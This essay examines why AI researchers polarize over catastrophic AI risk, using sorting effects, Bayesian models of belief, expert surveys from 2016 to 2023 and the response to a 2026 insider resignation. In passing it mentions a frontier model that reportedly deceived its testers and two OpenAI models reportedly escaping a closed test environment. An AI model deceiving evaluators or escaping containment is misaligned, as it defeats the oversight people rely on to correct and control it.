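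The groups largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, giving 90% and 88% chances that it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work. They differed over what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. These doubts are mostly about whether intelligence gives power and whether people can keep control.

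### Disagreement without bad manners

Two months of patient, moderated discussion hardly changed the sceptics' views, although seven of the 11 said they were satisfied with the other group and only one was dissatisfied. This is good evidence that the off-putting manner of some warnings is not the sole cause of the split. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would like a less polarised debate, also expect the differences in worldview to remain even if the tone improves.

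Most of the sceptics were general forecasters, who presumably had no AI company shares, no research career in machine learning and no open models to defend. People can evidently doubt the risk without any of these motives. But machine learning researchers might still have them, and the project included too few sceptical experts to show whether their doubts had the same source as the forecasters' doubts.

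The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had defended low estimates in the tournament, and people chosen for firm views may be unusually hard to persuade. If bad experiences with outreach had hardened some of them years earlier, eight weeks of polite discussion might not have reversed that. Blake complained that concerned people spend too much time in "silos" imagining disasters, which sounds at least partly like a judgment of the people themselves.

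Such stubbornness is fairly normal in adversarial collaborations, though. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in them were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these collaborations also produce new experimental results for the two sides to consider, whereas the participants in 2023 mostly had each other's arguments, and nobody could run the experiment that would settle the question.

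The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates and each other's rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful that real people start from the same assumptions. These participants did not, since one group began from how slowly the world usually changes and the other from what happens to less intelligent species. They also distrusted each other's reasoning. Their lasting disagreement could therefore be honest and still depend on whom they had learned to trust. For machine learning researchers, that trust may depend partly on their experience of the people who warned them.

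## How opinions can move apart without any reaction to outreach

Researchers can grow further apart and trust each other less without reactive polarization. Concerned people can gather in the same workplaces, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same report, and they can discount evidence from anyone who disagrees with them. Outreach can still affect each of these processes in other ways.

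### The same people in different places

Sorting changes a group's average opinion by changing who belongs to the group. Suppose a university department and a safety institute have ten researchers each, and in both places five people put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and five put it at 20%. Then three of the researchers who say 20% leave the department for the institute, and three who say 2% go the other way. The average estimate falls from 11% to 5.6% in the department and rises from 11% to 16.4% in the institute, although no one has changed their mind.

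| | Department average | Institute average | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the moves | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| After the moves | 5.6% | 16.4% | 11% |

The institute's average is now almost three times the department's, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who visited both places before and after would think that the researchers had polarized. A survey of all twenty would show no change, because ten people still say 2% and ten still say 20%. Sorting therefore can't explain the wide spread of estimates across the field, because people can only sort themselves by differences that already exist.

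People choose AI jobs partly based on their views on risk. According to Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic mainly for its reputation for safety. Departures can also change the mix of views at a company. Fortune (2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left. If less worried people replaced them, the average level of concern at OpenAI fell even if nobody there became less worried.

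People can leave AI companies without having changed their estimate of the risk. A Chinese article by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarizes New York magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to the summary, they had known about the dangers before they joined, and what changed was their trust in the companies. But the same article describes Coxon becoming frightened as he saw what the next models were expected to do, so his departure wasn't purely a matter of people sorting themselves by views they already held.

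### Safety researchers in 2021

People who worked on AI safety already gave much higher estimates of the risk from AI than the rest of the field before ChatGPT came out. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

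Machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Bensinger's question also covered futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of what was possible, so the results are not directly comparable. He also suspected that some people gave higher answers because they knew he thought the risk was high. But sorting probably explains part of the difference, because he sent his survey only to people who had chosen to work on the problem.

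Safety researchers' estimates also differed by employer. Respondents from MIRI gave an average of 80%, compared with about 21% for those from OpenAI. Only five people said they worked at MIRI, and a single survey can't show whether they held such high estimates before they joined or formed them there.

A second survey from about the same time shows how much a group's apparent opinion can depend on who is in it. In this survey, 75 people from a partly different set of organisations estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their median estimate was 10%, even though the question included deliberate misuse and so should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The format may also have mattered, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options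 below 10% and only two above 90%.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the claims that the United States must build self-improving AI before China and that each company must do so before its rivals. He granted that there were "real reasons to continue", including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have.

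If many concerned researchers left AI companies, the companies could become less concerned on average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 put the risk at 20% and 60 put it at 2%. Their average is 9.2%. If 30 of the concerned researchers leave and are replaced by people who put the risk at 2%, the average falls to 3.8%. The organisations that hire the researchers who left may also become more concerned.

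Some concerned people oppose Bengio's advice for this reason. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues that if a worried person refuses a safety job at a frontier company, the job will go to an equally able engineer who "won't care about existential risk". This may be too pessimistic, since people who apply for safety jobs are presumably more worried than most engineers. The effect on the company's average level of concern depends on who the replacements are, and Halberstadt gives no evidence about them.

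The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also objects to telling every concerned employee to quit. He would prefer a global pause, but if the race can't be stopped, he wants the leading companies to have good safety teams that can use any lead to make the AI safer before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. All of these writers take the danger seriously, so the argument could divide concerned researchers from one another as well as from sceptics.

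Sorting may also change people's minds. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, cite a 1950 study in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tended to adopt their neighbours' opinions. They also note that discussion among like-minded people can leave a group with stronger views than any member started with. If AI researchers behave similarly, an institute that hires worried people may make them more worried.

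### Two readers of one report

The opinions of people who stay where they are can also move apart, if they interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20% chance that the risk of catastrophe is real. A frontier company then reports that its new model deceived the people testing it. To interpret this, each researcher has to judge how likely such a report would be if the risk were real, and how likely it would be if it weren't.

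The first researcher thinks deception is a sign of the kind of AI that could escape control. She gives the report a 60% chance of appearing if the risk is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. Before reading it, she saw a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the report would appear and the risk was real, and a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) that it would appear and the risk was not real. Now that it has appeared, her estimate that the risk is real is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33%.

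The second researcher suspects the report is marketing. He thinks a company with a harmless model would advertise how cunning it is, while one that had found a real danger would be more inclined to keep quiet. He gives the report a 30% chance of appearing if the risk is real and 40% if it isn't. The same calculation lowers his estimate of the probability that the risk is real to 0.06 divided by 0.38, or 16%.

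Suspicion alone would not have lowered his estimate. If he had thought the company was equally likely to publish such a report whether or not the risk was real, he would have stayed at 20%. To become less worried, he had to believe the report was more likely if the risk was not real. After resigning, Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Antonin quotes, so he evidently expected some people to suspect a sales pitch.

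A researcher could also become less worried without suspecting the company of anything. In a 1991 study by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that was safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it wasn't. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) suggests that both groups may have been reasoning sensibly. Someone who expects breakdowns in any technology will be reassured that the safeguards worked, while someone who thinks a safe plant shouldn't break down will be alarmed. Similarly, one researcher may notice that an AI model deceived its testers, and another that the testers caught it.

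### When moving apart is reasonable

Jern and colleagues showed that the same evidence can move two people who reason correctly in opposite directions if they hold different beliefs about a third factor that affects the evidence. If the two agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move the same way, however far apart they start. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game in which white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Smith is the weaker one. For the AI report, the third factor is the company's reason for publishing it.

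Mixed evidence can have the same effect. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues show that this response can be rational, though many psychologists had considered it irrational. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. If she also believes that experts who are wrong produce biased studies, she has a reason to discount the study that contradicts her. With the probabilities in their example, reading both studies raises her confidence that the death penalty deters crime from 80% to about 88%. Bob, whose beliefs are the reverse of hers, goes from 20% to about 12%.

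A sceptical researcher who thinks alarmists dominate safety research could treat mixed AI safety results in the same way, and a concerned researcher who thinks the rest of the field is complacent could too. Neither has to be rude or self-interested to do this.

This shows that people *can* polarize for good reasons, but not that they usually do. Jern and colleagues don't claim to know what the people in the older studies were thinking. They also ran an experiment in which 417 people judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, first from a chart of past cases and then from two contradictory test results. When correct reasoning should have made people more confident in their first judgment, 43% of those prompted to consider which test was right became more confident, compared with 22% in a group whose test results favoured neither class. Without that prompt, the most common response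 was to become less confident, even though correct reasoning should have made people more confident. Jern and colleagues call the results "qualified support".

If an alarming report makes a reader who follows these rules less worried, he also has to accept the awkward consequence that the absence of one must make him more worried.

| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate beforehand | 20% | 20% |
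| Estimate if the report appears | 33% | 16% |
| Estimate if no report appears | 12.5% | 23% |

Each researcher's two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%. A sceptic who treats every alarming report as marketing and every quiet month as reassurance breaks this rule, because his estimate falls whatever happens. So does a concerned researcher who takes reports of deception as proof of danger and a lack of reports as proof that the models are hiding their deception. Either pattern would suggest motivated reasoning or some other error, not just different background beliefs.

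In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst raises a general objection to accounts like the one by Jern and colleagues. The standard theory requires people's current opinions to match their best estimate of what they will rationally think later. But people can often predict which way their opinions will move. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he gives ideological sorting as an example. A researcher who joins a safety organisation may well expect to be more worried in five years, which can't be rational on the standard theory. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but his defence requires giving up some of the theory's assumptions.

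### Discounting people who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall describe how a group can split even if all its members want the truth, see the same data and react to it in the same way. One of their examples is the long dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but one side considers the other quacks, and the other suspects it of serving insurance companies or industry.

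Their computer model contains between 2 and 20 scientists. It is easiest to picture them as doctors with an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. The simulation goes as follows:

1. Each doctor starts with a random estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better.
2. Those who put this chance above 50% try the new treatment on some patients. The others use the old one and so produce no new information.
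3. Everybody sees everybody's results.
4. All the doctors revise their estimates, but they discount results from colleagues whose estimates differ from theirs. The bigger the difference, the bigger the discount.
5. The doctors repeat these steps until they agree or their disagreement becomes stable.

The size of the discount depends on the gap between two people's estimates, *d*, and on a number *m* that sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. In the simpler version of the model, a doctor moves a fraction, 1 − *m* × *d*, of the distance she would have moved with full trust. If *m* is 2 and the gap is 30 percentage points, that fraction is 0.4. Once the gap reaches 50 points, the fraction is zero and she ignores the colleague.

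O'Connor and Weatherall give an example of two doctors who start out 60% and 30% confident in a new treatment. The first tries it on ten patients, and it works for seven, which raises his confidence to 88%. The second would rise to about 68% if she fully trusted his results, but she discounts them and reaches only 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43. If he produces more evidence, she will move only about 14% as far as she would with full trust.

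A slightly more sceptical doctor would have done much worse. On the same assumptions, if she had started at 25%, she would have moved to 36%, leaving a gap of 52 points between her and her colleague. She would then have ignored him entirely, and because her estimate was below 50%, she would not have tried the new treatment herself. After that, her estimate could have changed only if there were a third colleague with a view closer to hers, or if a run of bad results brought his estimate down.

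Without discounting, every simulated group ended in agreement, usually on the truth. With discounting, across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of groups agreed on the better treatment, 10% agreed on the worse one and 50% stayed divided. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings. A group counted as divided even if it had just one permanent dissenter.

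Opinions stay divided only if *m* is above 1, so that people with sufficiently different views ignore each other completely. When *m* is exactly 1, even sceptics keep learning a little, and everyone eventually agrees, though this takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Slow agreement may be almost as bad as none for a researcher who wants to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe within a decade or two.

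### How far the model applies to AI

In the model, only doctors who already favour the new treatment produce evidence about it. This fits the AI dispute rather well. Researchers who think catastrophic risk is a silly subject seldom spend years studying it, so much of the evidence reaches them from people they disagree with. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, each side expected to learn more from its own experts than from the other side's, which gives some support to the idea of selective trust.

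In other ways the comparison is poor. The doctors can repeat their test thousands of times, and the results eventually favour one answer. Nobody can do this with human extinction, and researchers disagree about what a test on today's AI systems shows about future ones. The model also doesn't show which side in the AI dispute is right.

All the simulated doctors report honest results, so distrusting them only does harm. Real scientists sometimes have good reason for distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. Frontier companies also have a financial interest in what people think of their models, so some suspicion of their reports is sensible. But it is a mistake to judge a source's reliability only by whether it agrees with you. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest watching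 instead for sources whose results persistently differ from most others.

They also suggest asking neutral researchers to review the evidence, which could help because both sides would give their evidence some weight. If *m* is 2, a person at 90% has no influence on a person at 10%. Someone at 50% is only 40 points from each, so both would give that person's evidence a fifth of its full weight.

### Where outreach could still enter

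Outreach could make selective trust worse by raising *m*. If *m* is 1, the first round of evidence would take the doctor who starts at 25% to about 50%, and she would keep listening. With *m* at 2, the same evidence would take her only to 36%, and she would then stop listening. If a campaign that she found insulting had raised *m* from 1 to 2, it would have helped create a lasting split, but the effect would appear only later, when evidence that persuaded her colleagues failed to persuade her.

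O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version with stronger distrust, in which people whose beliefs are far enough apart treat each other's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite. The distrustful group's estimates then fall towards zero. This comes closer to reactive polarization, and they compare it with the finding by Cook and Lewandowsky, in *Rational Irrationality*, that conservatives who learned of the scientific consensus on climate change moved away from it. But even in this version the distrust depends only on disagreement, so it would arise even if everyone were polite.

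People's beliefs about AI can lead them to strongly distrust the other side, whatever tone it takes. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes two schools of thought. People who expect AI to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution naturally want everybody to share it, and worry about a small group in one country controlling it. People who think AI could destroy the world within three years wonder whether those who believe this and build it anyway are "some kind of death cult".

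Outreach can affect the other processes too. A safety organisation's reputation for exaggeration could change how a researcher reads its next report, just as suspicion of marketing lowered the second reader's estimate. Recruitment for safety jobs and Bengio's essay are both forms of outreach. If they succeed, they move concerned people into different workplaces and widen the gap between institutions, even if everyone who hears the message likes it. Well-judged outreach could also narrow the split, for example by introducing researchers to someone whose views are close enough to theirs that they will listen.

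## Whether the split came before the outreach

If researchers disagreed about catastrophic risk from AI before anyone tried to persuade them of it, outreach can't have created the split, though it may have widened it later. The order is hard to establish because outreach has no clear starting date. Books, talks and donations came long before the public campaigns of 2023, and someone who was sceptical in 2016 might have been reacting to that earlier outreach.

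### Before there was a movement

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines might act too fast for people to intervene, so people should be sure of the purposes they gave the machines. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts and had popularized the term "machine learning", published a rebuttal in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. Nobody was campaigning on the subject then. Although two people don't represent a field, they were already arguing about whether AI could have goals its makers didn't intend.

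In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel of AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. It met at Asilomar in February 2009. Its report, published that August, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel also saw value in more research on checking how complex systems behave.

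Some outreach had begun by then. The organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had existed since 2000, Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* had sold well, and popular worry about such ideas was one reason for holding the panel. But the campaigners were few and had little standing among academics, so their moral pressure probably did not turn a panel of senior researchers into sceptics.

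The date counts more clearly against two of the other explanations. In 2009 no researcher held shares in a frontier company and nobody was proposing to ban open weights, so neither shareholdings nor proposed bans could have produced the panel's scepticism, though both could have reinforced scepticism later. Professional pride, scientific caution, long timelines and sincere doubts about the argument all remain possible explanations, since researchers already had those in 2009.

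Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because they thought opinion was already divided. They wrote that some people worried that superintelligence might come within decades and bring significant risks, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. This was their impression of the field rather than a finding, and Bostrom was himself a leading advocate of concern. But the division they describe is something like the present split, and it predates Bostrom's book that made the subject famous.

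### From *Superintelligence* to 2019

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Stuart Russell published a short statement of the same concern that November, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research.

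Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made his best-known remark on the subject two months later. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is about timing, since Mars might one day be overcrowded but nobody can usefully work on that now. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

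Ng's remark shows that a leading sceptic held his view eight years before the pause letter. But he made the remark just after months of publicity about killer AI, so it doesn't show that he held the view before he encountered any outreach.

The dispute over what experts believe is just as old. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked the AAAI's fellows, who are mostly senior researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 25% said never, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, and none said sooner.

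Allan Dafoe, who studies the politics of AI, replied with Russell in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't require it to come soon. They cited Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni had already objected to that poll's sample, which included people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI.

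Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and Etzioni had a fair point about the sample. A better source is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that AI Impacts and its collaborators carried out in spring 2016. The survey included an excerpt from Russell's argument that a very capable AI with slightly wrong objectives could do great harm. Of the respondents, 11% thought this was not a real problem, 19% thought it was not an important one, 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% one of the most important problems in the field. So the field was divided on the central argument seven years before the campaigns of 2023, though the answers were spread along the scale rather than concentrated at its ends.

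In 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Ng, Etzioni and LeCun were therefore all sceptics before the spring of 2023. If outreach caused their views, it must have been the earlier and generally milder kind.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, warned of a global arms race in a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. LeCun signed it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 were "overwhelmingly opposed" to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. The letter may have had little to do with their opposition, but an alarming message from the same organisation evidently didn't drive researchers away when they found the danger believable. Unlike a pause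 in AI development, a weapons ban also wouldn't have required most of them to give up anything.

### What changed between 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts asked researchers many of the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Several years of steady outreach took place between the first two surveys, and the spring of 2023 fell between the last two.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
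| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | Not published | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | Not published | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
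| Put Russell's argument in the top two categories of importance | 39% | 58% | 54% |

The published 2016 results give only medians for the long-run outcomes, so they can't show whether estimates of the chance of extinction became more spread out over the next six years. Over that period, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell, while the median for an extremely bad one did not rise.

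Other questions are more revealing because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full range of answers for both years. If outreach had driven researchers apart, support for safety research should have grown at one end of the scale and opposition at the other. Instead, the share who wanted "much more" priority for it rose from 14% to 33%, while the share who wanted less or much less fell from 13% to 11%. The share content with the existing level fell from 38% to 20%. The growth in support is more striking because the existing level had itself risen in the meantime.

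Opinion on Russell's argument moved the same way. The share who thought it identified no real problem, or an unimportant one, fell from 30% to 18%. Researchers' views on the argument for an intelligence explosion converged slightly. The share choosing one of the two most extreme answers, "quite likely" or "quite unlikely", fell from 37% in 2016 to 27% in 2022.

The results show no sign that the outreach of these years produced a backlash across the field. They are also poor evidence that outreach persuaded anyone, since AI improved enormously over the same period. Each wave of the survey also sampled whoever was publishing at the time, and by 2022 those were mostly different people. The 2016 team wrote to 1,634 authors from two conferences, while in 2022 half of the authors at the same two conferences came to about 4,300 people. The field had grown roughly fivefold, so newcomers could account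 for the whole change even if nobody who answered in 2016 had changed their mind.

Newcomers could also hide a backlash. If some older researchers turned against the subject while a much larger number of younger ones arrived interested in it, the totals would show growing support. Although the sceptics had only been outnumbered, they would seem to be dwindling.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 follow-up with all 352 people who had answered a survey in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, its team could match 49 to their earlier answers. The year by which those 49 together gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance. The main results for this group concern timing, so they don't show whether its members became more or less worried. In 2022 AI Impacts also invited everyone who had completed either earlier survey, but left their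 answers out of its published summary.

The 2019 survey also included a similar question about long-run outcomes, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in its fresh sample was 2%, down from 5%. This fall may reflect a change in wording rather than a backlash against the publicity of 2014 to 2017. Most respondents in 2019 were asked about a less demanding kind of AI, one that does over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The median was back at 5% three years later, when the original wording returned.

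The 2022 wave of the survey ran from June to August, months before ChatGPT came out. In it, 25% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at zero, 48% put it at 10% or more, and the other 27% gave something in between. Some of the zeros are probably rounded, but researchers were already widely divided before the alarm of 2023.

### The spring of 2023

The best-known warnings about AI came within eleven weeks of GPT-4's release, and the main political disputes followed.

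| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | AI Impacts carries out its second wave |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | *TIME* publishes an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
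| October 2023 | AI Impacts carries out its third wave |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a bill on catastrophic risks from AI |

These warnings differed greatly in manner. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. The extinction statement was a single mild sentence that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. If manner matters as much as the outreach explanation requires, the two should have had very different effects. But those effects are hard to separate, because the warnings appeared two months apart, while people were also getting used to GPT-4, and no survey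 of researchers came between them.

The best-known researchers who changed their minds around this time, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both became more concerned. Neither credits the campaigns, and both were already alarmed by the time the pause letter drew wide attention. No equally prominent researcher seems to have moved from concern to scepticism that spring.

Plenty of people did object. In June Meredith Whittaker called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that distracted from what regulation should address. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the design behind today's language models and runs the AI company Cohere, called spending all our time debating a superintelligence takeover "an absurd use of our time". These statements show irritation, but they aren't evidence that anyone had changed their mind, because people who had never believed in the danger had little reason to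 say so until it was on front pages.

The surveys are a better guide to how the field as a whole changed. Grace and colleagues asked two questions about extinction in both 2022 and 2023, and the answers barely changed. For extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from any advance in AI, the mean estimate rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, rose from 22 to 23 percentage points. For the same outcome through loss of control, the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%, and the standard deviation stayed at 26. The spread didn't visibly widen during the most intense period of outreach the field had known. But only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, and 162 the second, so either mean could have shifted by three or four points undetected.

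The results were different for the question about overall impact, which far more people answered. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% probability fell from 48% to 38%, too large a drop to be chance. Supporters of the backlash explanation could cite this as their best evidence, but average estimates of extremely *good* outcomes also fell slightly, so researchers had moved away from both extremes. If they had turned against the warnings, they should have become more confident that things would go well.

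The fall may also come partly from who finished the questionnaire. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the true share that year would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but a milder one would account for some of the difference. The wider range of venues in 2023 probably mattered less, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had opinions similar to the rest.

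Another question comes closer to measuring irritation. In 2022, 59% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, and in 2023, 55% did. That share should have risen if the spring's campaigns had convinced many researchers that the people raising the alarm were ignorant.

Researchers who had come to detest the subject might have ignored the survey, and the results would then understate any backlash. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions. About 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't respond, so that would be eight or nine of every 100 researchers invited. Even if all of them put the risk below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 38% to about 35%, so a boycott of that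 size could hide only a small backlash.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 may also have made researchers more worried while the campaigns made them less so, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Researchers certainly noticed the progress, because their timelines shortened sharply between these waves, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If timing drives concern, their estimates of the danger should have risen too, so something else may have kept those estimates from rising.

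The third wave closed on 24 October 2023, six days before Biden's executive order, so it came too early to capture most of the fights over regulation. The fiercest was over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported it, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. People who remember researchers becoming more hostile to one another after 2023 may be remembering this dispute, which was about laws, money and open weights as well as tone. AI Impacts carried out another wave in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ*. They would show whether estimates moved apart that year.

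### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 reached far more people than any earlier warning from inside a frontier company. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it passed 150 million views within days. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had made similar complaints. Leike's post about leaving drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

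Coxon's language was about as accusatory as a warning can be, since he said his former employers were gambling with everyone's lives. If moral pressure turns researchers away, this post should have done it. The public responses of prominent people look like this:

| Who responded | What they said | Sign of a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Supported the claim and put extinction within a decade above 10% | None, as he had worked on the problem for almost a decade |
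| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction | None visible |
| Joe Benton, then at Anthropic | Called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" | None visible, though he later left the company |
| Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board | Saw a meaningful risk of losing control very soon | More urgent than before, because of recent progress in AI |
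| A senior Pentagon official | Dismissed the warning as a doom loop | None visible |

All four researchers worked on AI safety and were concerned before Coxon posted anything. Only Christiano described a shift, which he attributed to what AI could now do, and Chivers notes that Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. The episode therefore shows concerned researchers speaking more openly rather than sceptical ones becoming concerned. Sceptical researchers' reactions are much less well documented, and the best-known rejection came from a government official.

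Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The marketing charge fits Coxon badly, because he had left the company after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and said in an interview that he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Even so, someone already inclined to see a sales pitch could read Hubinger's support as confirmation.

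A lot else was happening. *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared in July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity prices. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg suggests that this prepared the audience, and that Sharma's very similar warning came just too early to benefit. If he is right, the reaction to a warning depends heavily on its timing, and comparing reactions to two warnings reveals little about the effect of their wording.

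Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims. Among researchers, a cascade could make agreement look wider than it is, because it is easier to support a view publicly after respected colleagues have done so. In 2023 Sara Hooker saw people who raised existential risk at a conference feel marginalised. By late 2026 Hubinger could give a figure for the chance of extinction under his own name while leading a team at Anthropic. Some of the apparent rise in concern could be because speaking openly has become easier.

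Politicians responded faster than they had at any point in 2023. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. The gridlock between political camps that Amodei feared had not set in by then, at least on this question.

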